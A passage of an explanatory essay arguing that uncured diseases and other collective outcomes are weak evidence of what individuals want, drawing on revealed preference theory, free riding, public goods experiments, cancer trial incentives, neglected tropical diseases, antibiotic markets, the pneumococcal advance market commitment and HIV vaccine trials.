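# Why uncured diseases and other collective outcomes are weak evidence of what individuals want

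## The inference from uncured diseases to what people want

Alzheimer's disease destroys memory, then the ability to live alone, and eventually kills. Doctors can treat some symptoms, but nobody has found a cure. An observer who knew this and how much rich countries spend on other things might conclude that people do not much want a cure. People reason the same way about polluted rivers, bad schools and unpopular governments, inferring what a society's members want from the state the society is in.

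An uncured disease is weak evidence about what individuals want. It is some evidence, because people who badly want something usually act to get it. But several steps lie between one person's wish for a cure and the cure itself, and a failure at any of them can leave the disease uncured even if people want a cure.

### The chain of premises

Written out in full, the inference has four premises and a conclusion:

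1. People who want a cure will contribute to the search for one, or press their government to pay for it.
2. If enough people do this, the group they belong to will fund the research.
3. If the group funds the research, a cure will come.
4. No cure has come.
5. So people do not much want a cure.

If the first three premises held without exception, the fourth would prove that too few people wanted a cure, but all three have exceptions.

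Knowledge of how to cure a disease is largely a public good, which means that once it exists it benefits people whether or not they paid for it, and one person can use it without leaving less for others. Someone who wants the cure may therefore keep her money, because she would benefit anyway and her own contribution changes little. Economists call this free riding, and it can leave a cure unfunded even when people care about the disease.

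Politics can make the second premise false. Voters who want more medical research still have to act through parties, budget committees and elections fought over other issues. They may also keep quiet because of pluralistic ignorance, in which most people hold a view but wrongly believe that most others do not. The third premise depends on the science, because even funded experiments on a hard problem can fail for decades.

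Each of these failures leaves a disease uncured, and so does indifference. An observer who knows only that the disease is uncured cannot tell whether the cause is indifference or one of these failures.

Even without free riding, people's beliefs affect whether they act on what they want. In *Inefficient Doesn't Mean Indifferent*, the blogger Zvi (2018) described an argument he attributed to the economists Robin Hanson and Bryan Caplan: if people say they want X and do Y to get it, but don't do C, which would get them X cheaply, they must value X at less than the price of C. Zvi objected that this treats people's inefficiency at pursuing X as proof that they don't care about it. People also have to know that they can do C, believe that it would work, and not suspect that it has hidden costs. A man who dreads Alzheimer's but thinks research charities waste their money will give them nothing,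 so his donation record will look the same as that of a man who never thinks about the disease.

### Preference and choice

From here on, "preference" means a person's ranking of possible states of the world, including how much she would give up to get one rather than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes preferences as subjective comparative evaluations, meaning that each belongs to somebody and compares one thing with another. "She wants a cure" is therefore incomplete without a statement of what she would give up for it. Almost everyone would take a free cure over no cure, and the dispute is over how much they would give up for one.

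Economists have long tried to learn people's preferences from their choices. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice and dropping mental states from the theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most economists did not go that far, but they continued to infer preferences from choices. A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what someone chose among the options she had.

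Amartya Sen criticized the more radical version of the idea, Samuelson's proposal that choices define preferences. Under that definition, nobody can ask whether a person's choice matched what she preferred, because the two are the same. Sen's *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973) is the classic statement of this line of criticism. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that in revealed preference theory, a preference ordering is only a formal summary of choices, and the choices are assessed for consistency without regard to the motive behind them.

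Choices can mislead an observer who doesn't know the motives behind them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a dinner guest named Erna can take the last apple in the fruit basket or take nothing, and she takes nothing. If there had also been an orange, she would have taken the apple. She likes apples in both cases but is too polite to take the last piece of fruit. An observer who saw only her refusal would conclude that she prefers nothing to an apple. The risk of such a mistake is greater when the observer infers what a whole population wants from its medical research.

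### Choices reveal rankings only over available options

The definition of revealed preference limits what an observer can infer from choices, even if the observer sets motives aside. In the simplest form of the definition, a person reveals that X is at least as good for her as Y if she chose X from a set of options that also contained Y. If Y was never in any set she chose from, her choices do not rank X against Y.

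Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, applied this to a game with two players and two actions. In a medical version of the game, two laboratories each choose between an old and a new format for patient records, and they can pool their data only if the formats match. Both directors most want both laboratories to use the new format. Their second choice is for both to use the old one, and they rank the two mismatches equally last.

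The first director picks whichever format the second laboratory uses, which reveals that she ranks both "both new" and "both old" above a mismatch. Her choices never reveal which of those two she prefers, because she does not control what the other laboratory does. Both laboratories may stay with the old format for twenty years while both directors wish they had the new one, and nothing in their behaviour would show it.

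In the comments on Zvi's post, a reader called Hazard raised the same problem. Hazard imagined a game stuck in a bad equilibrium, a state that no player can improve by changing only her own action, and worried that revealed preference would make everyone look as if they liked it there. Dacyn replied that it would not, because no one has the choice between the bad equilibrium and a better one. To compare the two, an observer has to extrapolate from choices that people make when they are in control. Hazard accepted the correction. Dacyn was right, which means the fault lies in misuse of the method. Properly applied, revealed preference theory does not imply that people prefer a world with Alzheimer's in it.

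Nobody has ever faced a choice between a world with a cure for a disease and a world without one. People choose whether to give fifty dollars to a charity, which candidate to vote for, or whether to enrol in a drug trial. Some of these choices are decisive, meaning that they settle whether the chooser gets the thing in question. A patient who buys a drug that works makes a decisive choice about her own treatment. Someone who gives fifty dollars to Alzheimer's research decides where that money goes, but has almost no influence over whether Alzheimer's is cured.

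People still have preferences over things they cannot choose. Rubinstein and Salant mention the courses of action a man would favour if he became emperor of Rome, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a preference for winning a particular lottery prize. One way to learn about such preferences is to ask. A stated preference is one that an observer infers from what someone says, for example in a survey. People lose nothing by answering a survey inaccurately, and they like to sound generous, but researchers can use surveys to ask about options that people never get to choose.

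When a person's choice decides the outcome, it is some evidence of what they want, and a recent experiment gives an idea of how much. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026), 267 American adults chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions telling an AI agent how to choose for them. They later made 13 new choices. An AI model given only a person's earlier choices predicted 74% of the new ones, and the same model given only the written instructions predicted 71%. Two past choices were enough to match the accuracy of the instructions. The model predicted about half the participants better from their choices, a quarter better from their instructions, and the rest equally well from either.

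The three-point gap is small, and Ellis and Huang traced most of it to the difficulty of writing good instructions, because instructions that an AI wrote after facing the same task did about as well as the choice data. The result still favours revealed preference, but under conditions that suit it. Each participant saw the odds of two lotteries and chose between them knowing that the choice might be played out for real money, whereas a population with an uncured disease has made no such choice.

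Inferring what people want from what they choose also requires that they saw the options clearly. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) found that users asked for truthfulness more than for any other quality in an AI system, yet sometimes picked the answer with more errors. They may care less about truth than they claim, or they may have missed the errors, in which case their choices are no evidence of how much they value truth.

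Some machines learn what people want by watching what they do. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes one family of such methods, inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that people act so as to get roughly the most of what they value. A system that extended this assumption from one person's actions to the condition of a whole society could take an uncured disease as a sign that the society's members do not mind the disease.

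### Outcomes that nobody chose

An uncured disease is a collective outcome, meaning that many people's actions produce it together and no one of them chose it alone. The procedure that turns individual choices into a collective outcome, such as a vote or a market, is called an aggregation rule. To reason back from the outcome to what individuals want, one has to know the rule.

Suppose a council of nine votes on whether to fund dementia research, and the motion fails. Under majority rule, with no abstentions, at least five members voted against it. If the council requires unanimity, as many as eight members may have voted in favour. The public record shows the same refusal in both cases. People commit what psychologists call the group attribution error when they infer members' attitudes from a group's decision and neglect the rule that produced it. Markets weight people's wants by how much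 they can spend, so a disease of poor people can go without a drug however badly its sufferers want one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports one view on which preferences are states of mind, so institutions do not have them, even if an institution sometimes behaves as a consistent chooser would. On that view, "society chose not to cure Alzheimer's" is at best a figure of speech and gives no information about society's members.

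Economists who connect individual preferences with collective results usually reason from the preferences to the results. In *Empirical welfare economics*, Chambers and Echenique (2025) start from data on individuals' past choices and ask whether a given allocation of goods could be efficient, in the sense that nobody could gain without somebody else losing. The ranking they derive from those choices leaves some options unranked. So even an economist who has data on each person's past choices may be unable to tell which of two allocations that person prefers, and someone who observes an uncured disease starts without such data.

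### Weak evidence and no evidence

Statisticians measure the strength of evidence with the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if a hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A ratio near 1 means the observation is weak evidence.

Suppose twenty people share an office kitchen, and on Friday the sink is full of dirty cups. An observer starts out 50% confident that the staff do not mind a dirty sink. If they do not mind, the chance of finding it dirty is, say, 95%. If they do mind, the chance is still 80%, because each of them waits for someone else to wash up. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 divided by 0.80, or about 1.2, so the observer should move from 50% to 54%. An identical dirty sink is stronger evidence about a woman who lives alone, because she would probably have washed up if she minded. If the chance of a dirty sink is still 95%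 if she does not mind but only 20% if she does, the ratio is 4.75, and the observer should move from 50% to 83%.

The office sink is some evidence of what people want unless the ratio is exactly 1, and the same is true of the lack of a cure for Alzheimer's. People who did not care about the disease would hardly ever fund a cure, while people who cared a great deal would sometimes get one, so the lack of a cure is slight evidence of indifference. How slight depends on how often each of the three links in the chain holds. If each held 70% of the time, independently of the others, a strong wish would lead to a cure only about a third of the time.

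Some collective failures are stronger evidence of what people want. Adam Zerner, another commenter on Zvi's post, argued that if a useful tool has existed for a century and employers still do not use it, indifference becomes a good explanation. Zvi agreed, provided that the tool is well known, easy to copy, reasonably priced and clearly effective. A cheap, proven vaccine that people refuse would nearly meet those conditions. A cure for Alzheimer's meets none of them, because nobody has found one.

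### A cure for whom

The conclusion that "people do not much want a cure" does not distinguish between three preferences. A person can want a cure for herself, for her family, and for strangers, and she may want some of these much more than others. Someone can, without contradiction, be willing to sell her house to save her father and give twenty dollars a year to save other people's fathers.

The three preferences also lead to different behaviour. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a healthy woman is considering giving $100 to Alzheimer's research and that the gift would raise the chance of a cure by one in a hundred million. If she values a cure for herself at $1 million, the gift is worth one cent to her. If she values a cure for her father at the same amount, that adds another cent. But if ten million strangers have the disease and she values a cure for each of them at $1,000, the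 gift is worth $100 to her for their sake alone.

Her decision about the gift therefore depends almost entirely on how she feels about strangers. If she knows and believes these odds but refuses, an observer can infer that a stranger's cure is worth less than about $1,000 to her. Her refusal doesn't show that she would refuse to pay a million dollars for her own cure or her father's, because valuing either cure that highly would add only a cent to the gift's value to her.

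## Free riding and the funding of medical research

Most of the benefit of a gift to medical research goes to people other than the giver, because research produces knowledge. Unlike a pill, which is a private good because only one patient can swallow it, the knowledge of which pill to swallow is a public good. In the early 1980s Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, two doctors in Perth, found that a bacterium causes many stomach ulcers, which meant that antibiotics could cure them. A doctor in Lima can use that finding without leaving less of it for a doctor in Oslo, and neither had to help pay for the work in Perth.

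Governments can reduce free riding with patents. A patent lets the inventor of a drug stop other firms from selling it for some years. The inventor can then charge more than the drug costs to make, which gives firms a reason to pay for research. But a firm can hardly profit from discovering that an old, cheap antibiotic works against ulcers, and a patent on a drug earns little if the patients are poor. Research in these cases depends mostly on taxes and donations.

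### Samuelson's condition and Olson's large groups

In 1954 Paul Samuelson, who had earlier proposed defining preference by choice, published the standard rule for how much of a public good a society should provide. Samuelson later described his paper as a mathematical exposition of a theory that went back to Italian, Austrian and Scandinavian writers. Under the rule, one adds up what each person would pay for a little more of the good, and provides more for as long as the total exceeds the extra cost. If b₁ is the first person's marginal benefit (what she would pay for one more unit), b₂ the second person's and so on, and c is the cost of that unit, the right amount is the one at which

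b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ = c.

The benefits are added because everybody uses the same unit of the good. James Buchanan's *Pure and Impure Public Goods* contrasts this with bread. Nobody else values the bread you eat, so every term in the sum except yours is zero, and the condition reduces to the ordinary market rule that you buy bread until another loaf is worth no more to you than it costs.

Bergstrom (1993) pointed out in *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes* that this simple form of the condition ignores how taxes distort people's behaviour, for example by discouraging work. If raising a dollar in tax costs the economy $1.30, then a research programme with a budget of $20 million costs the economy $26 million, and its total benefits have to exceed that amount.

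A government that knew everyone's benefits could use Samuelson's condition to set a research budget, but a self-interested person deciding whether to donate compares the cost only with her own benefit. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups therefore tend not to provide themselves with public goods. One member of a small group may gain so much from a good that he will pay for all of it himself. In a large group, each member usually gets a tiny share of the benefit, and nobody notices if one of them stops paying. Olson held that even if all the members of such a group agreed that they wanted a good and would gain from it, they would not act voluntarily to get it.

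Large groups do sometimes organise, and Olson argued that they do so by either forcing people to pay, as governments do, or offering something that only contributors get. One of his examples was the American Medical Association, which lobbied for all doctors but gave its members journals and help with malpractice suits. A doctor might join for the help, and the dues would also fund the lobbying. The size of the association's lobbying budget would then be poor evidence of how much doctors cared about its politics.

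### A cure worth five times its cost

Suppose a million people each value a cure at $100, and finding it would cost $20 million. Together they value the cure at $100 million, five times its cost, so by Samuelson's condition they should have it. Suppose also that the chance of finding the cure is proportional to the money spent on research, so a $20 gift raises that chance by one in a million.

One of these people considers giving $20. Her own expected gain is $100 multiplied by one in a million, or $0.0001. If she and everybody else care only about their own benefit, they all keep their money and get no cure.

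Now suppose that each person valued the cure at $1. The cure would be worth $1 million in total, a twentieth of its cost, so funding it would waste money. A self-interested giver would expect to gain $0.000001 from her $20. She would again give nothing, and there would again be no cure.

| | Each person values the cure at $100 | Each person values the cure at $1 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the cure to all million people | $100 million | $1 million |
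| Cost of the cure | $20 million | $20 million |
| Giver's own expected gain from a $20 gift | $0.0001 | $0.000001 |
| Everyone's expected gain from a $20 gift | $100 | $1 |
| Do self-interested people fund the cure? | No | No |

Both populations are certain to lack a cure, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1. Seeing no cure therefore doesn't help an observer tell whether these people value one at $100 or $1.

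A gift that covers some fraction of the $20 million cost buys the same fraction of the cure, so a gift of any size benefits a self-interested giver only if she values the cure at more than $20 million. Apart from billionaires, hardly anyone could value a cure highly enough to fund it out of self-interest.

A vote on a tax would distinguish the two populations. If a majority could tax everybody $20 to fund the cure, each person who valued the cure at $100 would gain $80 and vote for the tax, while each person who valued it at $1 would lose $19 and vote against it. People's preferences are the same in the vote as in the appeal for gifts, but only the vote lets each person choose between paying along with everyone else and having no cure.

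### What refusing to give reveals

Most people are not purely self-interested, and a refusal to give can reveal something about how much they care about others. A $20 gift in the population that values the cure at $100 produces an expected benefit of $100, nearly all of it for strangers. If the giver values a dollar of benefit to a stranger at 20 cents, the strangers' share is worth just under $20 to her, and her own expected benefit of $0.0001 brings the total to just over $20. So anyone who knew these numbers and weighed each stranger's benefit at 20% or more of her own would give. If someone who knows them refuses, an observer can conclude that she weighs strangers' benefits at less than 20% of her own.

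As with the $100 gift to Alzheimer's research, her refusal is almost no evidence of how much she wants the cure for herself. Among people who value the cure at $1, a refusal would not even be evidence of a lack of concern for strangers. Someone who cared about every stranger as much as herself would rightly keep her $20, because giving it would buy only $1 of benefit.

If a cure would help more people at the same cost, refusing to help fund it is stronger evidence that someone cares little about strangers. If ten million people each valued the cure at $100 and the cost stayed at $20 million, a gift would be worthwhile to anyone who valued a benefit to a stranger at least 2% as much as the same benefit to themselves. Olson's argument therefore applies to self-interested people in large groups and not to altruists, who have more reason to give when more people will benefit.

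The inference also depends on her beliefs and on what else she could do with the money. She may think her $20 would change nothing because the government will fund the research anyway. Or suppose she gives the $20 to a charity that buys mosquito nets, because she thinks nets save more lives per dollar. She has then refused to fund the cure even though she cares a great deal about strangers.

### Experiments on public goods

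In a laboratory, an experimenter can fix how much a public good is worth to each person and then watch how much people contribute. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, put 44 students at the University of Zurich into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens, which they later exchanged for money. A student could keep her tokens or put some into a common project. Every token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four members, including those who had put in nothing. If g is a student's own contribution, her payoff was

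20 − g + 0.4 × (the sum of all four contributions).

Each token put into the project therefore earned the group 1.6 tokens but left its owner 0.6 tokens worse off. Each student ended with 32 tokens if all four gave everything and 20 if all four kept everything. But if one student kept her 20 tokens while the other three gave all of theirs, she ended with 44 and they ended with 24 each. A student always earned the most by giving nothing, however much the others gave.

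Each student made two decisions without knowing what the others had done. She first chose how many tokens to contribute, then filled in a table showing how much she would give for each possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20 tokens. A die picked one member of each group whose table would determine her contribution, while the other three contributed the amounts they had first chosen. Both decisions could therefore affect real earnings, which averaged about $21. The students played only once, so nobody could have given to earn a reputation, and all of them had correctly answered ten questions testing their understanding of the payoffs.

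Thirteen of the 44 students were full free riders, who entered zero in every row of the table. Twenty-two were conditional cooperators, who gave more if the others gave more, though most of them gave a little less than the others did. Only four students matched the others exactly across the whole table. Six students matched the others up to about ten tokens and then gave less as the others gave more. The remaining three fitted none of these patterns.

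The outright contributions averaged 6.7 tokens, about a third of what each student had, even though every student would have earned more if all of them had contributed everything than if none had contributed anything. An observer who saw only that average might have wrongly guessed that the students were lukewarm about the project.

The tables also show how much people's contributions depend on what they expect others to give. A conditional cooperator who expects the others to give 18 tokens may give 16, but the same person, with the same wants, may give nothing if she expects nothing from them. Two groups of identical people could end up with one project fully funded and the other unfunded because they started with different expectations. *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* notes that standard theories of altruism do not predict this, because under those theories a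 person gives the same amount in this game no matter how much the others give. A single figure for how much someone cares about strangers, such as the 20% above, therefore cannot describe a conditional cooperator, whose refusal to give may only mean that she expected others to refuse.

Fischbacher and colleagues used the tables to suggest why contributions fall in nearly all experiments in which a group plays repeatedly. In an invented example, half the members of a large group give nothing and the other half give 80% of the previous round's average. If the average starts at 10 tokens, it falls to 4 in the second round, 1.6 in the third and 0.64 in the fourth. By then the group gives almost nothing, though half the members would still give 16 tokens if the others gave 20. This explanation assumes that people's tables don't change with experience. When the researchers asked the students to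 fill in a hypothetical table after the experiment, their answers were almost identical to the first ones, but these students had played only one round.

Forty-four students are a small sample, but later studies have found the same main pattern. Christian Thöni and Stefan Volk reviewed 17 replications in *Conditional cooperation: Review and refinement* (2018) and found that conditional cooperation was the most common pattern and free riding was frequent. Few people gave a fixed amount regardless of what others gave.

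Changing the rules can raise contributions without changing what the good is worth to anyone. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, let group members pay to reduce one another's earnings. Members punished free riders heavily, even though it brought them no material benefit, and contributions rose.

The laboratory game gives people more reason to contribute than a medical charity does. A student was certain to get back 40% of every token she put in, while the woman in the example can expect to get back 0.0005% of her $20. Each student also had to predict what only three other people would do. The experiments are good evidence that people hold back from contributing to things they want, but we can't reliably estimate from them how many people would hold back from funding a cure.

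### How much of a cure's value the inventor captures

Even with a patent, a firm cannot collect everything a drug is worth to the people who take it. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in the United States captured about 2.2% of the value of technological advances between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to consumers. Philipson and Jena estimated in *Who Benefits from New Medical Technologies?* (2005) that innovators captured 5% of the value of HIV drugs introduced from the late 1980s onwards.

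A firm that expects to capture 5% of a cure's value will spend $20 million on finding it only if the cure is worth more than $400 million. The cure in the example is worth $100 million, or $100 per person, so the firm would expect to make only $5 million and would not fund the research. It would fund the research if people valued the cure at $500 each, but its refusal doesn't show whether they value it at $100 or $1.

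Firms still do some medical research when they can capture only a small share of its value. HIV drugs saved so many years of life that even 5% of the drugs' value was a great deal of money, and firms developed them. Firms pass over projects that cost less than they are worth to patients but more than a firm could expect to earn from them. Heavy investment in a disease is fairly good evidence that somebody will pay for treatment, but a lack of investment has many more possible explanations.

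### Cancer research and the length of trials

Firms also avoid projects that take a long time to pay off. In most industries, including drugs, a firm applies for a patent when it makes a discovery, not when it starts selling the product. A US patent lasts 20 years from the application, so each year of testing leaves one less year of protected sales. Managers who care too much about short-term profits would also avoid slow projects, regardless of how patents work.

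Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, studied how these delays affect cancer research. A firm seeking approval for a cancer drug usually has to show that patients who take it live longer. This takes much longer to show when most patients would survive for years without the drug than when they would die within months. They compare two prostate cancer trials published in 2011. A private firm funded a 3-year trial in patients whose cancer had spread, while the US National Cancer Institute funded an 18-year trial in patients whose cancer had not. A firm that patented its drug at the start of an 18-year trial would have two years of the patent left at the end, not counting any extension.

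In a registry of trials covering 1973 to 2011, about 12,000 trials enrolled patients whose cancer had spread to other parts of the body, about 10% of whom survive for five years. Just over 6,000 trials enrolled patients whose cancer had not spread, about 70% of whom survive that long. More than 17,000 trials enrolled patients whose cancer had come back, and fewer than 500 tested ways of preventing cancer. Counting trials per year of life that each group of patients loses to cancer changed the pattern little.

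These counts could mean that people care more about a few extra months for the dying than about not getting cancer, but they could equally mean that prevention is scientifically harder. Budish and colleagues acknowledged that it is hard to tell whether research is missing because of delay or because of low demand or poor scientific prospects, and they looked for cases in which these explanations would lead to different results.

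Blood cancers help show whether firms avoid patients with a good outlook because trials take too long, or because of low demand or hard science. Researchers testing a drug for leukaemia or lymphoma can often use blood counts as a stand-in for survival, so a trial in patients with a good outlook need not take longer than one in patients with a bad outlook. If low demand or hard science were the reason, firms should avoid patients with a good outlook in blood cancers too. Budish and colleagues found no tendency for research to fall as survival rose in the cancers where researchers could use such stand-ins. The American Economic Association's *Are there "missing" cancer drugs?* (2015) describes a matching pattern in survival. Between 1973 and 2003, patients with both the more and the less deadly blood cancers came to live longer, whereas in other cancers the gains were mostly among patients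 with the deadliest forms.

The second test compared private with public funding. A government that cared only about patients would also prefer quick projects to slow ones, since a drug that arrives sooner helps people sooner. Public funding fell as survival times rose, but private funding fell significantly more. Evidence on prevention supports the same conclusion. US regulators had approved six drugs for preventing cancer, and all six approvals relied on a stand-in for survival or on publicly funded trials.

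Budish and colleagues estimated that American patients diagnosed in 2003 alone lost about 890,000 years of life because of the delays. At $100,000 per year of life, a common valuation, the loss is $89 billion. The estimate assumes that faster trials would have had the same effect on other cancers as on blood cancers, so it is much less certain than the trial counts.

In *Biases in Characterization of Oncology Trials for Policy Decisions*, Barker compared the registry that Budish and colleagues used with ClinicalTrials.gov, a larger US database. Barker found systematic differences between the two and recommended against using the smaller registry for policy. Errors in the registry could distort the number of trials at each stage, but they could account for the results of both tests only if they differed between blood cancers and other cancers and also between private and public trials.

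*Research Priorities and Resource Allocation in the Investigation of New Drugs* presents data as contradicting the result from Budish and colleagues. Drug companies mainly sponsored trials on breast, lung, prostate and colorectal cancer, and patients with three of those four often live a long time, which makes trials slow. But these cancers are also among the most common, and a large market can make up for slow trials. Budish and colleagues compared stages of cancer and allowed for the number of patients in each group, so both findings can be true.

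According to *Comparison of Sales Income and Research and Development Costs*, cancer drugs accounted for about half of all pharmaceutical trials in 2017, and high returns may have drawn money away from other diseases. Patients, insurers and governments pay a lot for cancer drugs. This is evidence that people badly want treatment, but not that they want it more than prevention, because nobody could buy preventive drugs that firms had not developed.

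### Diseases of people who cannot pay

A firm deciding whether to develop a drug has to consider how much patients, or somebody acting for them, can spend. Suppose 100 million people have a disease and each can spend at most $2 on a cure. That market is worth $200 million. Another disease affects 100,000 people whose insurers will each pay $50,000, so its market is worth $5 billion. Devpolicy Blog's *A not-for-profit medicine development model to address global health inequities* (2026) puts the cost of bringing one medicine to market at more than $1 billion. At that cost, a firm would develop the drug for the 100,000 and not the one for the 100 million, even if the 100 million offered everything they had.

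This is roughly the position of people with neglected tropical diseases such as sleeping sickness, leprosy and elephantiasis. According to World Health Organization figures reported in allAfrica's *Progress Against Neglected Tropical Diseases Requires Sustained Action* (2026), 1.41 billion people needed treatment or other measures against these diseases in 2024. Since 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration has approved more than 1,000 drugs with new active ingredients. According to Devpolicy Blog, 13 of them are for neglected diseases, malaria or tuberculosis.

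The most complete record of research spending on these diseases is an annual survey called G-FINDER. Impact Global Health's *Smart Decisions* (2025) reports a total of $4.17 billion for 2023, nearly $650 million below the 2018 peak. Spent entirely on the diseases of the 1.41 billion people in the World Health Organization's count, that would have been about $3 a person, but much of it went elsewhere, including $806 million to tuberculosis, which is not in that count. That same year, countries agreed at the United Nations to aim for $5 billion a year for tuberculosis research, as TB Alliance's *Funding for TB and Neglected Disease Research Must Increase* (2025) notes. TB Alliance develops tuberculosis drugs and has an interest in more funding, but the gap between the target and the spending does not depend on its opinion.

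Governments provided 63% of the 2023 total, which Impact Global Health describes as a record low. Swissinfo's *Swiss non-profit drugmakers team up as funding shrinks* reports that drug companies' research spending on neglected diseases also fell, from $824 million in 2018 to $623 million in 2024. There is no reason to think that people with sleeping sickness wanted a cure less in 2024 than in 2018.

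A small number of donors supplied nearly 80% of international aid for neglected tropical diseases between 2018 and 2024, according to allAfrica. In 2025 the US government withdrew almost all its support for health work in poorer countries, which seriously hurt the non-profit organisations that develop drugs for diseases of poverty. An observer might learn something about the American government from that decision, but not how much patients in Congo want to live.

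Where donors have paid, the results have sometimes been very good. Cases of sleeping sickness have fallen by 98% since 1999, and only ten people caught Guinea worm disease in 2025. Non-profit developers have also produced drugs that firms would have had little reason to sell cheaply. Swissinfo reports that the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative developed a hepatitis C treatment that initially sold in Malaysia for less than $300, while a patented drug for the same disease cost $11,000. The initiative did this by working with drug companies, which agree to share their compounds and expertise because it keeps to diseases they have neglected or abandoned.

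The neglect of these diseases is better evidence of what people in rich countries want. They could fund much more of this research and have not, which suggests that they do not place a very high value on curing distant strangers. But the evidence is still limited, because a potential donor in a rich country has the same reasons to hold back as the woman with $20, and many have never heard of elephantiasis.

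### Antibiotics that doctors keep in reserve

New antibiotics sell badly in rich countries too. Bacteria evolve resistance to any antibiotic that doctors use widely, so doctors keep new ones in reserve for infections that older drugs cannot treat. A course of treatment usually lasts days or weeks, and most patients do well on cheap generic drugs. A firm that invents an excellent antibiotic may therefore sell very little of it for years.

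The American company Achaogen won approval for a new antibiotic, plazomicin, in June 2018 and filed for bankruptcy in April 2019. The drug's low sales are weak evidence that the public had little use for new antibiotics, because much of the benefit goes to people who never take them. A patient having a hip replaced is safer because a reserve antibiotic exists, just as a householder is safer because there is a fire station nearby, but the patient pays the inventor nothing unless she needs the drug.

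Governments can pay to keep antibiotics in reserve. In 2022 the National Health Service in England began paying fixed annual fees, of up to £10 million each, for access to two antibiotics. The fees do not depend on how many doses doctors use, so the makers have no reason to push sales. Another approach is to fund development directly. The Global Antibiotic Research and Development Partnership, a non-profit set up in 2016 in response to the collapse of antibiotic research, recently brought a new treatment for gonorrhoea to approval.

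### The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

Donors have also tried changing how they pay for vaccines. Pneumococcus is a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis, and it used to kill hundreds of thousands of young children a year, most of them in poor countries. A vaccine became available to American children in 2000, but it was expensive and did not protect against some strains common in Africa and Asia. Most children in poor countries went without a pneumococcal vaccine for the next decade.

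Once a firm had built a factory to make vaccines for those children, governments and charities would be the only large buyers, and they could push the price down until it barely covered the cost of making each dose. The firm would then never recover what it had spent on the factory. A firm that expected this might not build the factory, even if the buyers would have been willing to pay a price that covered both the factory and the doses.

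An advance market commitment is meant to solve this problem. Before firms invest, donors agree to pay a good price for a vaccine that meets set standards, provided that poor countries ask for it. In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion for pneumococcal vaccines, and the scheme opened in 2009. A firm that joined received about $7 a dose for an early portion of its sales. In return it had to supply further doses for ten years at no more than $3.50 each. GSK and Pfizer were the first to sign up.

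Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder reviewed the scheme in *Advance Market Commitments: Insights from Theory and Experience* (2020). By then more than 150 million children had received the vaccines, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. Coverage in poor countries had also caught up with the rest of the world faster than it had for the vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. Donors had made no such promise for the rotavirus vaccine. This suggests the scheme helped, but the two vaccines differ in other ways, and nobody can know how many children would have had the pneumococcal vaccine without it.

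Critics doubted that such promises would do much for research. In *Making Practical Markets for Vaccines* (2005), written before the pneumococcal scheme existed, Donald Light attacked a proposal for a $3 billion commitment. He cited the economist Amy Finkelstein's finding that firms spent only about six cents more a year on research for each extra dollar of yearly revenue they expected from a vaccine. By Light's account, it was large firms that responded, and they began testing vaccines that had already been developed. The small firms that did most of the inventing came in later, if the market lasted.

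Light's objection fits the pneumococcal scheme fairly well. GSK and Pfizer were already close to finishing their vaccines when the donors made their promise, so the money can hardly have caused the inventions. Médecins Sans Frontières later complained that donors had overpaid two companies that were already making large profits on the same vaccines in rich countries. Defenders can answer that the scheme's main purpose with a nearly finished vaccine was to get firms to build factories for poor countries, where children had waited years for vaccines that rich countries already had. Finkelstein's six cents measures research spending, not the number of doses firms produce, so it does not show whether the factories would have been built anyway.

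The donors put in more money as well as promising it in advance, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the promise. But parents in poor countries already cared about pneumonia before 2009. An observer who judged their wishes by the number of vaccinated children would have wrongly concluded that they were nearly indifferent to their children's health before the scheme and devoted to it a few years later.

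## Scientific difficulty

Donors could get pneumococcal vaccines to children in poor countries because firms had already developed vaccines that worked. Governments, charities and companies have paid for decades of research on some other diseases without finding a vaccine or a cure. The third premise of the inference, that a cure will come if the group funds the research, is false in these cases.

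### Forty years of HIV vaccine research

Scientists identified HIV as the cause of AIDS in 1984, and many expected a vaccine to follow quickly (*Progress and Challenges in HIV-1 Vaccine Research*). The first small trial in people began in 1987 and the first large one in 1998. The table lists the 1998 trial and four later ones, with figures from *Progress and Recent Developments in HIV Vaccine Research* and *Navigating the Complexities of HIV Vaccine Development*.

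| Trial | Began | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAX004 | 1998 | about 5,400 | No protection |
| RV144 | 2003 | 16,402 | 31% fewer infections |
| HVTN 702 | 2016 | 5,407 | No protection |
| Imbokodo | 2017 | 2,636 | 25% fewer infections, possibly by chance |
| Mosaico | 2019 | 3,900 | No protection |

These five trials enrolled almost 34,000 people. The vaccine in RV144 protected too few participants to be worth selling, and the redesigned version tested in HVTN 702 did not work at all. Merck's trial stopped in 2007 after monitors found evidence that the vaccine was raising the risk of infection in some men, according to Hindustan Times' *Train the cell, then deploy*.

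The later HIV vaccine trials, Imbokodo and Mosaico, both had rich sponsors: the drug company Janssen, the Gates Foundation and a US government institute. The vaccine also looked promising. According to *HIV Vaccine Development at a Crossroads*, it had given monkeys 67% protection against a related virus. It failed in people, and the sponsors stopped the trials early.

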